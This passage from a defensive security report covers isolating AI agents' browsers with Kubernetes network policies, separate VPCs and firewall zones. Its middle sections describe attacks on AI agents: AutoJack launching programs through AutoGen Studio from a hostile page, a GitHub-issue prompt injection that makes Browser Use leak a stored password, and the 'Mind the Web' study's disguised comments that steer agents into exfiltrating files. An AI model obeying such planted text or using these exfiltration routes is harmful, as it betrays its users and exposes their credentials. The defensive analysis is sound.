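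CVE-2025-1974 opened a path from the pod network to the whole cluster in a very common configuration. NCSC Ireland, the country's cybersecurity agency, classified it as a failure of isolation, and its alert listed no known exploitation at the time.

### The Docker socket

Docker's daemon runs as root unless the operator chooses rootless mode, and Docker's security documentation advises that only trusted users should control it. Programs on the same machine normally send it commands through the Docker socket, a file whose permissions determine who may use it. By default, any user who can list containers through the socket can also create them.

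Access to the socket amounts to root access on the host, even without a software flaw, because Docker lets a user start a container that shares any of the host's folders, including the top-level one. Tenable's *1.1.2 Ensure only trusted users are allowed to control Docker daemon* explains that the container can then change the host's files without restriction. For example, an attacker could add a login key for the root user or replace a program that the host runs at startup.

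Operators still mount the socket into containers because some programs need to control or observe other containers. A build system may need to create images, and a monitoring tool may need to list running containers. In an AI system, an orchestrator might use the socket to start a new browser for each session. Mounting it takes one line of configuration, and the program then works as if it ran directly on the host. The Kestra container in Microsoft's August account had this kind of access.

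Mounting the socket as read-only prevents a container from replacing the socket file, but the container can still send commands through it.

A network rule cannot block the socket, because commands sent through it never cross the network. The operator has to remove the mount from any container that does not need it, and the browser's container almost never does. If the orchestrator needs to start containers, a small intermediary program can accept only the commands required. Rootless mode also reduces the damage, because the daemon then has only an ordinary user's rights, though that user's files and other containers remain at risk.

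Even if only the orchestrator has the socket, the orchestrator still needs protection from the browser, because a browser that can exploit a flaw in the orchestrator would gain the socket indirectly. A network rule that stops the browser from opening connections to the orchestrator helps prevent this.

Kubernetes nodes have a similar socket for the software that runs their containers, and an attacker who reaches it can start containers without going through the API server. Kubernetes recommends restricting the socket to root and forbidding pods from mounting it.

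### When Docker's API listens on the network

The Docker API usually listens on the local socket, but as How-To Geek notes, an operator can also expose it over HTTP to manage containers from another machine. If the daemon does not check client certificates, any machine that can connect has the same power as a local user of the socket. In the reference deployment, an attacker with code execution in the browser pod could then take over the Docker host without stealing a password.

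Operators can close this path either by filtering the port so that only the machines that manage containers can reach it, or by requiring client certificates. Those who need remote access should do both, because a stolen certificate gives full control to anyone who can reach the port. Those who don't need it can turn off the network listener.

An operator can also expose the API without knowing it. In August 2025 Docker fixed CVE-2025-9074, a flaw in Docker Desktop, its application for running containers on personal computers. The flaw let any Linux container reach the engine's API at an internal address, even if the user had not mounted a socket or turned on the option to expose the API. The possible results include controlling other containers and creating new ones, according to INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute (*CVE-2025-9074*, 2025).

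On some Windows installations, a container could also mount the host computer's drive. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could alter the host's files to gain administrator rights, and gave the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9074* (2025) credits Felix Boulet and Philippe Dugre with finding the flaw and says it affects versions from 4.25 until 4.44.3, which fixed it.

Docker sells a feature called Enhanced Container Isolation, which further restricts what containers can do to the host. According to Docker's announcement, the feature did not mitigate this flaw. It could not help because the attacker only had to send requests to an API that accepted them, without breaking out of the container.

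The flaw matters most to developers who test browsing agents on their own computers, since companies do not usually run production servers on Docker Desktop. Updating Docker Desktop was the proper fix. Changing the container's permissions would not have blocked access, because the API required no credentials. A rule blocking the container's connections to all internal addresses should have stopped the attack even if its author did not know about this API, whereas a rule blocking only known dangerous addresses would probably have failed.

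In April 2026, Docker fixed two other flaws, both in Model Runner, its tool for running AI models locally. Each let a container execute code on the host through a different model-serving program. It is unclear from Docker's short notices whether a network rule would have blocked either one.

### What attackers do inside real clusters

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described a common pattern in attacks on Kubernetes. Once attackers can run code in a container, they inspect its environment and look for service account tokens. They then test what each token allows and use the permissions they find to move to more valuable workloads or to the company's cloud account.

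Attacks on the React2Shell flaw followed this pattern. The flaw let attackers on the internet run code in web applications, often inside Kubernetes pods. It became public on December 3, 2025, and Unit 42 saw the first attacks on cloud services between December 5 and 7. Attackers took tokens from the pods and queried the API server to find out what the tokens allowed them to do. In several cases they also collected cloud credentials from environment variables and the metadata service. Some installed cryptocurrency miners or backdoors, and others went after database passwords.

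These attackers started from almost the same position as someone with code execution in a browser pod, so the cases are a useful guide to what would happen next. Network rules can stop the attacker from testing a token at the API server, contacting the metadata service or connecting to another pod, but not from first reading the token or an environment variable, because that happens inside the container. Permission changes work earlier because they leave the attacker nothing useful to find, and they still help if the attacker sends the credentials elsewhere.

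Some of this work is now automatic. Unit 42 describes a worm, spread by a group called TeamPCP, that checks whether it is running in a Kubernetes cluster. If so, it downloads a separate program to collect credentials and explore the cluster through the API. A token that expires after an hour limits how long an attacker can keep using it, but the attacker may steal data before it expires.

A single token can give attackers access to a company's most valuable systems. In mid-2025, Unit 42 saw attackers, whom it linked to a North Korean group, break into a cryptocurrency exchange. They compromised a developer's computer through targeted phishing, then used the developer's active cloud session to start a malicious pod in the production cluster. The pod exposed the token of a powerful management account.

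The attackers used that token to list Secrets, plant a backdoor in a production pod and move into the exchange's wider cloud systems. They stole cryptocurrency worth millions. A network policy around an existing pod would not have prevented the first step, because the developer's session already had permission to create a new pod. Narrower permissions for the developer and the management account would have made each step harder. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face also involved cluster credentials.

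The frequency of such attacks is harder to establish. Unit 42 found suspicious activity that might indicate token theft in 22% of the cloud environments it observed in 2025. It also reported that alerts related to token theft in Kubernetes rose by 282% in a year, from 122,465 to 467,658. Of the 2025 alerts, 275,210 came in December, which Unit 42 attributes to React2Shell. Excluding December from both years, the rise was about 70%. Alerts are not confirmed intrusions, and their number may also depend on how many customers Unit 42 monitors and on changes to its detection rules.

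## Demonstrated attacks that begin with a web page

Researchers have built working attacks that start when a browser loads a hostile page, although none of the intrusions described so far began in a browser that a company ran on its own servers. Some use a script in the page, some steer an AI agent, and some run code in the browser itself. Browser makers designed most of their protections for human users, and several of these work less well when software or an AI model controls the browser.

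### What browsers block

The same-origin policy compares the protocol, host name and port of two addresses, so two services on one machine count as separate origins if they use different ports. Before sending some kinds of request to another origin, such as a request to delete something, the browser checks whether the server there accepts them. Browsers skip this check for simple requests that an ordinary web form could send.

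MDN's *Local network access* describes web pages that send requests to a visitor's router to change its DNS settings, which is easier when the owner has kept the default password. The attacker's DNS server can then send the visitor to fake sites. A service on a company network is vulnerable to the same kind of attack if it acts on simple requests without checking who sent them.

WebSockets give a page more freedom, because it can open one to a server on another origin and read what the server sends back. The browser adds a header that names the page's origin, but the server has to check that header and refuse unwanted connections. If it doesn't, a hostile page can exchange messages with the server.

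In DNS rebinding, the attacker makes an internal service appear to belong to the attacker's own site. After the browser loads a page from the attacker's domain, the attacker changes the domain's DNS record to point to an internal address. The browser compares host names, not IP addresses, so it treats the internal service as the same origin and lets the page's script read its replies. A service can defend itself by rejecting requests that use an unfamiliar host name. Requiring a login also helps, because the browser does not send the internal site's cookies to the attacker's domain.

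### Chrome's permission for local network access

Chrome has restricted requests to local networks since version 142, according to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026). It sorts addresses into three groups: public ones on the internet, local ones on a private network, and loopback ones, which lead back to the same machine. A public website needs permission to contact a local or loopback address, and a local website needs it to contact a loopback address. The site must also use HTTPS, or Chrome refuses the request without asking.

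Thompson (2025), writing on behalf of Chrome's developers in *Intent to Ship*, explained that the check is mainly meant to stop websites from sending harmful requests to devices such as routers. Chrome performs the check after looking up a hostname's IP address, so it should also stop many DNS rebinding attacks, in which the page comes from a public address and its later requests go to a private one.

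The permission has several gaps that matter for a browser on a server:

- **Opening a page directly.** Chrome does not restrict navigation in the main window, because people need to open their router's settings page. A steered agent can therefore still open an internal address, and so can a screenshot service that follows a redirect.
- **Requests between local addresses.** A page on one internal site can send requests to another internal site without this permission. An attacker who plants a script on an internal page could use it to contact other services in the same network segment.
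- **Older versions.** The first version of the permission did not cover WebSockets. Google's *Chrome 147* (2026) added them in April, together with WebTransport, a newer kind of two-way connection. A test version that Google (2026) announced in September extends the check to Background Fetch, which lets a site download files in the background.
- **Company settings.** An administrator can allow every website to reach the local network, or tell Chrome to treat chosen private addresses as public.

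Google suggests using the last setting to mark the shared address range 100.64.0.0/10 as public for some VPN and proxy arrangements. Some Kubernetes clusters also use that range for their pods, so an administrator who follows this advice to fix a VPN problem could remove the protection from those pods as well.

In automated tests, where nobody can answer the permission prompt, Chrome has refused the request. This is safe for a browser that only needs the public web, but it can break tests of internal applications, which gives their operators a reason to grant the permission in advance or turn the check off.

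The check can also have bugs. Version 147 fixed a flaw that let an attacker bypass the check's limits on navigation. Arawa's *CVE-2026-5881* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 5.4 out of 10. A network filter outside the browser does not depend on this code, so it would still block the connection.

### AutoJack

In June 2026 Microsoft described AutoJack, an attack in which a web page loaded by an AI agent started a program on the agent's machine. The attack targeted AutoGen Studio, an open-source tool for building and testing agents. AutoGen Studio can connect agents to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Some of these tools run as programs on the same machine, so AutoGen Studio had a WebSocket service that could start them.

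The service had three weaknesses, and the attack needed all of them:

- It accepted connections only from pages whose origin was the local machine, on the assumption that such pages were trustworthy.
- It did not require a login. AutoGen Studio's general login check skipped MCP addresses because the WebSocket code was supposed to make its own check, but the developers had not written one. An operator who turned on logins protected the rest of the interface and left this service open.
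- It took the name of the program to start from the connection request. It did not compare the name with a list of approved tools, so a caller could start any program on the machine.

To test the attack, the researchers wrote a small agent that summarised web pages and ran it on the same computer as AutoGen Studio. They then asked it to summarise a page they controlled. Within seconds of the agent's headless browser loading the page, a script connected to AutoGen Studio, and the Windows calculator opened on the desktop. An attacker could have started a more harmful program in the same way.

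AutoGen Studio started the calculator under the developer's account, so the attacker did not need a browser flaw or a sandbox escape. The model did not have to obey hidden instructions either, because the user had supplied the page's address. An attacker who could not choose the address might steer the agent to the page with a comment on a news site. A prompt-injection filter might catch that comment, but Microsoft notes that its own filter does not stop a script once the page has loaded.

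### Why the origin check failed

An origin check protects a person whose browser visits a hostile site. The browser reports the site's true origin to the local service, which refuses the connection because the origin is an outside one. This works because the attacker controls only the page's script, which cannot change the origin the browser reports.

An agent can break that assumption. If it has a tool for running code, the attacker may get it to connect from an ordinary program, which can put any origin in the header. The attacker could also get the agent to open the local service's own page and use its controls. The connection would then have a genuine local origin, although the instructions came from outside.

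It is less clear how the check failed in the demonstration. Microsoft argues that anything the agent loads inherits the identity of the local machine. But a headless browser, like a visible one, normally reports the origin of the page it has loaded, so an outside page should have failed the check. Chrome's newer permission should also have stopped a public page from opening the WebSocket, if the browser was recent enough to enforce it.

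One possible explanation is that the researchers served the test page from the same computer, which would have given it a local origin, so Chrome would not have asked for permission. However, Microsoft's description gives the page an outside address. The other two weaknesses are easier to confirm from the code Microsoft published. They would have been serious even with a perfect origin check, because any program on the machine could connect without a login.

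### What fixed AutoJack and what would have contained it

The developers changed AutoGen Studio so that MCP requests go through the normal login check. The server now also stores each program's launch details under a random identifier and refuses connections with unrecognised identifiers, so an attacker can no longer name a program in the connection request.

According to Microsoft, the flawed MCP service never appeared in a release on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Its researchers inspected the current release, 0.4.2.2, did not find the service, and concluded that the flaw affected only developers who had built the program from its source code before the fix. OffSeq's *AutoJack* lists two pre-release versions, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, as affected, so the exposure may have been slightly wider, though Python's installer normally ignores pre-releases unless the user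 asks for one.

A network policy or a separate VPC would not have stopped this attack, because the connection never left the machine. The operator would first have to separate the browser from AutoGen Studio, which in Kubernetes means running them in separate pods. The browser could then no longer reach a service that listens only on the loopback address.

Microsoft recommends running the agent's browser under a different user account or in its own container or virtual machine. A separate user account limits which files an attacker can open, but it does not by itself block a loopback connection. Microsoft also advises developers to require a login for every powerful local service and to list the programs each service may start. Microsoft expects similar flaws elsewhere, because many development tools trust connections from their own machine and developers often run browsing agents on that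 same machine.

### The Browser Use allowlist flaw

Mudryi and colleagues found a flaw in Browser Use, CVE-2025-47241, that let a steered agent leave the sites its operator had approved. The agent was supposed to check the host in each web address against a list of permitted domains. The code kept only the text before the first colon in order to remove any port number.

The researchers' example led to a service on the agent's own machine. An attacker could also use the flaw to identify services running on that machine and on internal networks, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025). Browser Use fixed the check in version 0.1.45.

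INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) rates the flaw 4.0 out of 10 (medium severity), far below the researchers' 9.3. The danger depends on where the agent runs. In the reference deployment, a steered agent could have used the flaw to open every internal web service in the segment. If the browser had no route to internal machines, the flaw would have exposed only services on the browser's own machine and other public sites. A network filter would not have had this flaw, because it checks the address of the actual connection rather than the text of a link.

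The researchers also demonstrated an attack that stole a password, which they rated 8.8. They gave a Browser Use agent a user name and password and asked it to read the issues in a GitHub repository. One issue contained instructions, disguised as a new task, to send the agent's stored credentials to the researchers' site.

Browser Use tried to protect credentials by showing the model only placeholders. When the model told the agent to type a placeholder into a page, the software replaced it with the real value. The attack exploited this substitution, which let the model send the attacker a password it had never seen. If the password belonged to an internal application, the attacker could use it wherever that application accepted logins.

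### "Mind the Web"

Hostile text can steer an agent even on an otherwise harmless site. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) built a travel site about European cities where visitors could post comments and images. They posted instructions there and asked four agents (OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator) to do ordinary tasks, such as summarising a page.

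Most of the instructions looked like help with the task. One comment claimed the page was out of date and directed the agent to a newer version elsewhere. The researchers found that disguising instructions as help worked better than openly telling the agent to ignore its user. Filters that remove scripts from comments do not stop the attack, because it uses only ordinary text.

The researchers defined nine types of harmful result and demonstrated examples on different agents. Do Browser joined a video meeting with the user's camera on, and in another test sent a saved Facebook password to the researchers' server. Browser Use opened the computer's hosts file, which can list the names and addresses of other machines, and sent its contents to the researchers. In a Kubernetes pod, an agent with similar file access might be able to send out the service account token.

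Shapira and colleagues tested each attack on Browser Use 20 times with GPT-4o and 20 times with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Attacks that disrupted the task or sent the agent to another site succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials. Those that stole files or posted on social media succeeded in 80 to 100%. The researchers sometimes reworded the more complex instructions to suit a model, so these rates apply to attackers who can test their wording first. Both models are now old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

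Operator was harder for an attacker to steer because it often asked its user to confirm an action. But it posted an unwanted comment after the user said they were going for coffee and wanted the agent to handle the whole task. A company that runs agents unattended also gives up this protection.

Where the agent runs also affects what an attacker can gain. The researchers classify all nine harmful results as possible for an agent that runs as an extension in the user's own browser, but only four for an agent in a remote sandbox with no saved logins: stopping the task, trapping the agent in a loop, sending it to another site and making it return false information. They based this on the agents' designs and did not test the same agent with and without isolation.

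None of the tests sent an agent to an internal service. In one, Operator left the travel site for a BBC page. An attacker would need the same kind of redirection to send an agent to an internal dashboard, and it would work only if the browser had a network route to the dashboard.

Shapira and colleagues suggest using a second model to check each proposed action against the user's task. This model would not receive the web page, so hostile text on the page could not influence it directly. They also recommend limiting which sites an agent may open. Browser Use's developers, responding to their report, likewise pointed to domain allowlists and to accounts with few privileges. CVE-2025-47241 is a reason to enforce the allowlist outside the agent as well.

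### Code execution in the browser

Attackers who can run code in the browser's container don't need to manipulate a model. They usually start with a flaw in the renderer, the part of Chromium that processes a page's text, images and scripts. Inside the sandbox, the renderer can open files and network connections only through a more privileged browser process, which can deny its requests.

On Linux, Chromium's sandbox relies on two kernel features. Namespaces give a process a restricted view of the machine, and a system-call filter limits which kernel operations it can request. Docker's default settings stop an ordinary process from creating the namespaces Chromium needs, so the operator can either write a security profile that allows them or start Chromium without its sandbox. Turning the sandbox off takes one startup option, which helps explain why Li and Wang found so many teams doing it.

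Allowing the namespaces has a drawback too, because it exposes more of the kernel to code inside the container. It is usually still the better choice for a browser that loads untrusted pages. Mudryi and colleagues add that operators often loosen sandbox rules to let the browser use a GPU. In their example, an agent opens a PDF and the loosened rules let another program start with access to the user's files.

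Browser makers are also removing some of the flaws that attackers need. In Chrome 147, Google replaced part of the XML parser, which was written in C, with code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Such errors in C code can let a hostile page run its own instructions. The change does not yet cover XSLT, an old method of transforming XML documents, which Google plans to remove from Chrome.

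These improvements reach a server only when its operator updates the browser. Google plans to move Chrome to a two-week release cycle, so a browser in an unchanged container image will fall behind more quickly. Attackers can study each published fix to find the flaw it corrects. Musch and colleagues found outdated browsers even when the release cycle was slower.

The threat model by Mudryi and colleagues ranks these dangers by combining the likelihood of an attack with the harm it could do. They rate prompt injection critical and a badly configured sandbox high. They rate escape from the container to its host only medium, although they list cluster takeover among its possible results. The medium rating may be fair for an updated browser with its sandbox on, where an attacker must exploit several flaws, but it is too low for an old browser that runs as root without a sandbox, especially if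 the container has access to the Docker socket.

They give an exposed debugging port a low rating. Other software can use this port to control Chrome, read its pages and take screenshots, normally without a password. In their example, an outsider takes screenshots of the login codes on an agent's screen. A low rating makes sense if few machines can connect to the port. In a shared network segment, however, an attacker who takes over one browser could control the others through their debugging ports, along with any accounts they are logged in to. Operators can make the port listen only on the loopback address or block connections between browser pods.

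### Where the demonstrations stop

Most of these demonstrations end at the first machine. AutoJack opened a calculator on the developer's computer, and the Browser Use example pointed to a service on the agent's own host. *Mind the Web* took a file from the user's computer and sent it to an outside server. Li and Wang went further and reached a cloud metadata service through a screenshot browser. None of these researchers reported logging in to a company's database or taking over its cluster.

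Researchers have good reasons to stop at the first machine. Opening a calculator is enough to prove that an attacker can run a program, and breaking into further systems could cause harm or exceed the researchers' permission. The next steps, such as using the open services and stolen tokens described earlier, are also well documented. But whether each step works depends on the network, and a demonstration on one computer cannot test whether a filter would have stopped the attacker at the next one.

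The demonstrations also provide little evidence of how often such attacks would succeed against real companies, because researchers choose the software, its settings and usually the page that the agent visits. A success rate of 80 to 100% on a test site shows that the attack is reliable under those conditions, but not how many deployed agents have the same weakness or how many of them can reach anything valuable.

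## How zones, network policies and separate VPCs block connections

Suppose an attacker can run code in the browser pod of the reference deployment and tries to connect to each of the other seven components. Which attempts fail depends on whether the operator filters traffic inside the cluster with a Kubernetes network policy, around a separate VPC, or at the edges of a zone between two firewalls.

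### How Kubernetes evaluates network policies

By default, a Kubernetes pod can make and accept any connection. Once a network policy selects the pod, then in the directions that policy covers, Kubernetes allows only the connections that some policy lists. A policy on incoming connections leaves outgoing ones unrestricted. A policy that doesn't name a direction always covers incoming connections, but it covers outgoing ones only if it contains outgoing rules. An empty policy on the browser pod therefore leaves an attacker free to connect anywhere from it, even if the operator meant it to block everything.

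Policies can only grant permissions. When several policies select the same pod, Kubernetes adds their permissions together, and their order makes no difference. If the platform team gives the browser pod a strict policy and the application team later writes another that lets every pod in the namespace connect to PostgreSQL, the browser pod can connect too, despite the strict policy. Browsers should therefore have their own namespace, where very few people can write policies.

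Both the sender's outgoing rules and the receiver's incoming rules must allow a connection, which gives some protection against mistakes. If the browser's rules mistakenly let it connect to PostgreSQL but PostgreSQL's rules admit only the application, the connection fails. Replies to a permitted connection are allowed automatically, so the browser needs no separate rule to answer the orchestrator.

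A small mistake in the configuration file can change what a rule allows. For example, adding one hyphen can turn a rule that admits only pods labelled "client" in Alice's namespaces into one that admits pods labelled "client" in the policy's own namespace and any pod in Alice's namespaces. The Kubernetes documentation advises operators who are unsure to check how the cluster has interpreted the policy.

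### A default-deny policy for the browser pod

AWS's *Network security* recommends starting with a policy that blocks everything in a namespace, then adding an exception for DNS, then any others. For the browser's namespace, the complete set of rules would be:

- No pod may open or accept any connection.
- Browser pods may send name lookups to the cluster's DNS service.
- Browser pods may connect to a filtering proxy, on one port.
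- The orchestrator may connect to browser pods, on the port that controls the browser.

The rule that blocks everything should select every pod in the namespace, including any that someone forgot to label. The proxy and the orchestrator need matching rules at their own ends.

The filtering proxy fetches web pages for the browser. It should accept connections only from browser pods and refuse to contact internal addresses. It has to look up each host name itself and check the resulting address before connecting, because an attacker could otherwise use a public name that points to an internal machine.

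An operator can avoid running a proxy by letting the browser connect directly to every address outside the company's private ranges. But the operator then has to list every internal range correctly, including the cluster's pod addresses and the metadata service, because the browser can reach any range missing from the list. With a proxy, the browser's policy is short and does not change when the company adds an internal network, although the proxy's own list still has to be right.

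An attacker who controls the browser can use DNS to send data out of the network. The attacker registers a domain, encodes stolen data in names under it, and asks the cluster's DNS service to look them up. The DNS service then passes the queries to the attacker's name server. This gives the attacker little extra if the browser can already open any public website, but it gets around a rule that limits the browser to a few approved sites. A browser that uses a web proxy normally leaves name lookups to the proxy, so the operator may be able to narrow or remove the exception that allows DNS traffic.

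If the orchestrator starts a new browser pod for each task and creates the pod's network policy at the same time, the pod may run unprotected for a while. Kubernetes isolates a new pod before it starts only if the network plugin has already processed the policy. A permanent policy on the namespace avoids this gap.

Tightening a network policy during an intrusion may not close connections that are already open, because Kubernetes leaves that behaviour to the network plugin. An operator who wants to cut off an attacker quickly should also delete the pod.

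### Where network policies stop working

If the cluster's plugin does not enforce network policies, the API server still accepts them, so the operator sees a complete set of rules and no error. The connection test that Li and Wang recommend would reveal the problem.

Even with a suitable plugin, a pod can always exchange traffic with the node it runs on, so the browser can still reach its own node's kubelet on port 10250, where only the kubelet's authentication protects it. It can also reach anything else that listens on the node's address, such as a Docker daemon with its network API turned on. Operators can reduce this risk by reserving some nodes for browsers.

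Host-network pods, which use their node's network address instead of their own, are another exception. Kubernetes does not define how policies apply to them. Most plugins ignore their labels and treat their traffic as the node's, so a policy would usually not apply to a browser pod with host networking. The *Threat Model* for Cilium, a widely used network plugin, lists such pods among the positions from which an attacker can bypass some of the plugin's controls.

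Host networking can also weaken the protection of inference servers, where operators sometimes use it to give GPUs faster access to the network. A policy that selects those servers by label may then have no effect, leaving the browser's outgoing rules as the only filter.

Access to the API server needs separate testing. Pods usually reach the server through an internal service address, which the cluster rewrites to the server's real address. If the real address is outside the cluster, Kubernetes does not guarantee that address-based rules will apply to the connection. If an operator allows a broad range of addresses but excludes the API server's, the exclusion may have no effect.

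Network policies also cover only TCP, UDP and SCTP, which carry nearly all application traffic. Plugins differ in how they handle other protocols, such as ICMP, which the ping command uses. The standard policies cannot log blocked connections, so an attacker could try every port in the cluster without the policy system recording it.

### Rules based on names

Standard policies identify outside destinations by IP address, which suits a company's own servers better than public websites. A site's addresses can change at any time, and large hosting networks often serve many unrelated sites from the same address. According to AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network policy capabilities*, rules that use domain names work better for connections that leave the cluster.

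A plugin such as Cilium enforces these rules by watching the replies to a pod's name lookups and allowing connections to the addresses returned for permitted names. Permitting one site can therefore also permit other sites at the same address.

Some firewalls check the site name in the connection instead. Vercel, a cloud hosting company that sells sandboxes for AI agents, runs a firewall outside each sandbox. The firewall reads the site name that a client sends unencrypted at the start of a secure connection, and checks the name against one list and the destination address against another (Tuttle, 2026, *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*). Tuttle warns that a policy engine and a proxy may parse the same host name differently, which would let an attacker through. The Browser Use allowlist flaw was a similar parsing error.

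Name-based rules are most useful for an agent that works on a few known sites. They also suit the model gateway, which needs to reach only its AI providers. The browser in the reference deployment searches the whole web, so nobody can list its destinations in advance. It needs a rule that allows public addresses and blocks internal ones.

### Cluster-wide administrator policies

Ordinary policies can only add permissions, so a platform team cannot use them to stop another team from opening a connection. ClusterNetworkPolicy, a newer kind of Kubernetes object, lets an administrator write rules that deny traffic across the whole cluster.

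Administrators can place these rules in either of two tiers. Rules in the Admin tier come first, and developers cannot override them. Rules in the Baseline tier come last and apply only where no ordinary network policy covers the pod. *KEP-2091*, the original Kubernetes proposal, explains that there are two tiers because some rules should be strict, while others should be defaults that developers can change.

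An Admin rule can accept a connection, deny it or pass it on. Kubernetes' *API Overview* explains that a pass rule skips the remaining Admin rules and leaves the decision to the namespace's own policies and the Baseline tier. In the reference deployment, the administrator could accept the browser's connections to DNS and the proxy, then deny its connections to everything else in the cluster. The application team's PostgreSQL policy would no longer give the browser access to the database.

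The Baseline tier can apply default deny to every namespace, including ones created later. Kubernetes' *API update for v1alpha2* (2025) gives an example that blocks all incoming connections in the cluster unless a developer's policy allows them. A new database would then start out closed to the browser, even if the team that installed it had written no network policy.

Support is still uneven. *Network Policy API v0.2.0 released* (Seetharaman, 2026) announced the first version in June as an alpha release and listed Calico, Kube-OVN and a reference implementation as supporting it. The developers were aiming for a beta around the end of the year. According to the Kubernetes design proposal, domain names work only in rules that allow traffic, so an administrator cannot use them to block a particular site.

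Amazon's hosted Kubernetes service, EKS, began supporting cluster-wide policies in December 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (2025). It added name-based rules at the same time, but only for machines that its Auto Mode manages. Auto Mode can also deny traffic by default for a group of nodes and log network events to a file, according to AWS's *Learn about VPC Networking and Load Balancing in EKS Auto Mode*.

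### Why a separate VPC survives a cluster takeover

Network policies depend on the cluster they protect. Kubernetes stores them in the API server, so an attacker with full control of the cluster can delete them all, including the administrator's. Software on each node filters traffic, and an attacker who becomes root on a node can tamper with the filtering on that node, as Cilium acknowledges.

A VPC's routes and filters are set in the cloud provider's systems, so changing them requires cloud credentials with the right permissions. Control of a Kubernetes cluster does not automatically provide those credentials. If the browsers run in their own VPC, an attacker who takes over everything there still cannot change the boundary protecting the production databases without them.

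For this to work, the browsers need their own cluster or virtual machines. If their nodes belong to the production cluster, they have to communicate with its API server, and an attacker who takes over the cluster controls both the browsers and production. The browser cluster also must not hold cloud credentials that can change the network. This is easy to get wrong because clusters often run programs that use such credentials to adjust cloud firewall rules for load balancers. Putting the browser VPC in a separate cloud account limits the damage if an attacker steals those credentials.

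### Routes and peering

A VPC's route table determines where traffic can go. A company can privately connect two VPCs through peering if their address ranges don't overlap. One VPC's owner requests the connection, the other accepts it, and each then adds a route to the other's addresses, according to AWS's *How VPC peering connections work*.

VPC peering is not transitive. Suppose the company peers its browser VPC with a shared-tools VPC, which is also peered with the database VPC. Traffic from the browser cannot pass through the tools VPC to the databases. An attacker who takes over a machine in the tools VPC can still open a new connection to the databases from there, so the rule prevents accidental routes but not a two-step attack.

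The browser VPC cannot use the internet gateway, NAT gateway or VPN of a VPC it is peered with. The browser therefore cannot reach the company's offices through a VPN attached to the tools VPC. The browser VPC needs its own NAT gateway for web access.

Peering allows connections in both directions, which is more than the reference deployment needs, so the company relies on security groups to block the rest. The default AWS rule allows all outgoing traffic, and an operator who wants to restrict the browser has to replace it. Replies to permitted connections pass automatically, as they do with Kubernetes policies.

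Security groups do not filter traffic to the metadata service or to Amazon's DNS service. The operator has to restrict the metadata service in other ways, and AWS's *Security group rules* points to a separate DNS firewall for filtering lookups. Changing a rule also leaves existing connections open until they time out. To cut them off at once, AWS's *Security group connection tracking* recommends a network ACL, which checks each packet on its own.

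### Private endpoints

A private endpoint gives one VPC access to a single service in another, without joining the two networks. Only the VPC that uses the service can start a connection, according to AWS. The two VPCs can have overlapping addresses.

In the reference deployment, the company could put its browsers behind a load balancer in their own VPC and offer them as a service through an endpoint in the orchestrator's VPC. The orchestrator could connect to a browser and receive its responses, but a compromised browser would have no private route back. If an agent needed an internal dashboard, the company could create a second endpoint in the opposite direction for that dashboard alone.

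Hosted browsers can use a similar arrangement. Google's agent platform runs sandboxes that can drive a web browser, and Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Service Controls and Private Service Connect with sandboxes* explains how to send their outgoing traffic through a customer's VPC. The example firewall allows connections only to named hosts on the standard HTTPS port. Google also turns off forwarding to public DNS to prevent attackers from smuggling data out in lookups.

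The choice of VPC matters because the sandbox's traffic enters it from an internal address. If a customer selects the production VPC and writes a broad firewall rule, the browser can again reach the databases. Adeboye (2026), in *How to design networking for secure AI-agent sandboxes*, lists this among common mistakes, because a sandbox should not get access to everything else in a VPC just by being inside it.

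### Zones and remote browser isolation

Companies faced a version of this problem long before AI agents, when employees' browsers began running programs embedded in web pages. One answer was remote browser isolation, which runs the browser on a separate machine and shows only its output on the employee's computer. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published one such design, ReCoBS, in June 2006, according to Allianz für Cyber-Sicherheit's *Remote-Controlled Browsers System (ReCoBS)* (2006).

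BSI later turned the design into formal requirements for certifying products, published as *Common Criteria Protection Profile for Remote-Controlled Browsers Systems (ReCoBS)* (Kreutzmann, 2008). The browser runs on a server in its own zone, and firewalls separate it from the internet and the company's internal network. The employee's computer sends key presses and mouse movements to the server and receives pictures and sound. Copying text between the computer and the server is optional and off by default.

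The firewall has to enforce five rules:

- Internal machines can reach the browser server only on the port meant for remote control.
- Only the approved client program can open that connection.
- The browser server can never open a connection to an internal machine.
- Internal machines cannot reach the web except through the browser server.
- Nothing but the remote-control protocol may pass between the two sides.

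The ban on connections from the browser server gives the same protection as default deny in the reference deployment. The ban on other routes to the web is easier to overlook. A company could isolate its browsers and still let the orchestrator download pages with a simple tool, which would bring untrusted content straight into the internal network.

Kreutzmann expects attackers to take over the browser server occasionally and tries to leave them little to use. The server has its own login system, and employees must not reuse passwords from the internal network. It stops all of a user's programs at logout, and at fixed intervals it resets itself and checks for altered files. It cannot share storage or a backup system with internal machines. Downloads must take a separate route, such as the company's mail scanner or a holding area from which internal machines collect them.

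Ordinary remote-desktop software does not meet these requirements because it usually offers extra channels that malware could use to reach the employee's computer. BSI's *Remote-Controlled Browser System (ReCoBS)* says the design takes more effort to set up than other methods, and advises against using the server for sensitive web content because the browser there is still exposed to attack. For networks with highly sensitive data, Kreutzmann recommends physically separate computers instead.

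The idea remains in official guidance. BSI recommends an isolated, virtualised browser where a company needs extra protection, according to *IT-Grundschutz Compendium 2023 recommends virtual browsers* by Rohde & Schwarz, which sells such a browser.

The firewall rules also work well for browsing agents, but converting pages to pictures protects an agent less than it protects a person. A picture cannot carry a working script, so the page's code cannot harm an employee's computer. However, a model that reads a screenshot may follow instructions written in it, and those instructions arrive over the connection that the firewall is meant to allow.

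### Which connections survive under each design

The table applies four designs to the reference deployment. In the original single segment, the browser can open every connection listed. The network policy column assumes the default-deny rules above, a plugin that enforces them and a browser pod in the production cluster. In the other columns, the browsers have their own machines or cluster.

| Connection from the browser | Network policy with a proxy | Separate VPC with peering | Separate VPC with a private endpoint | BSI-style zone |
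|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public websites | Open through the proxy | Open | Open | Open |
| Orchestrator | Blocked | Depends on its security group | Blocked | Blocked |
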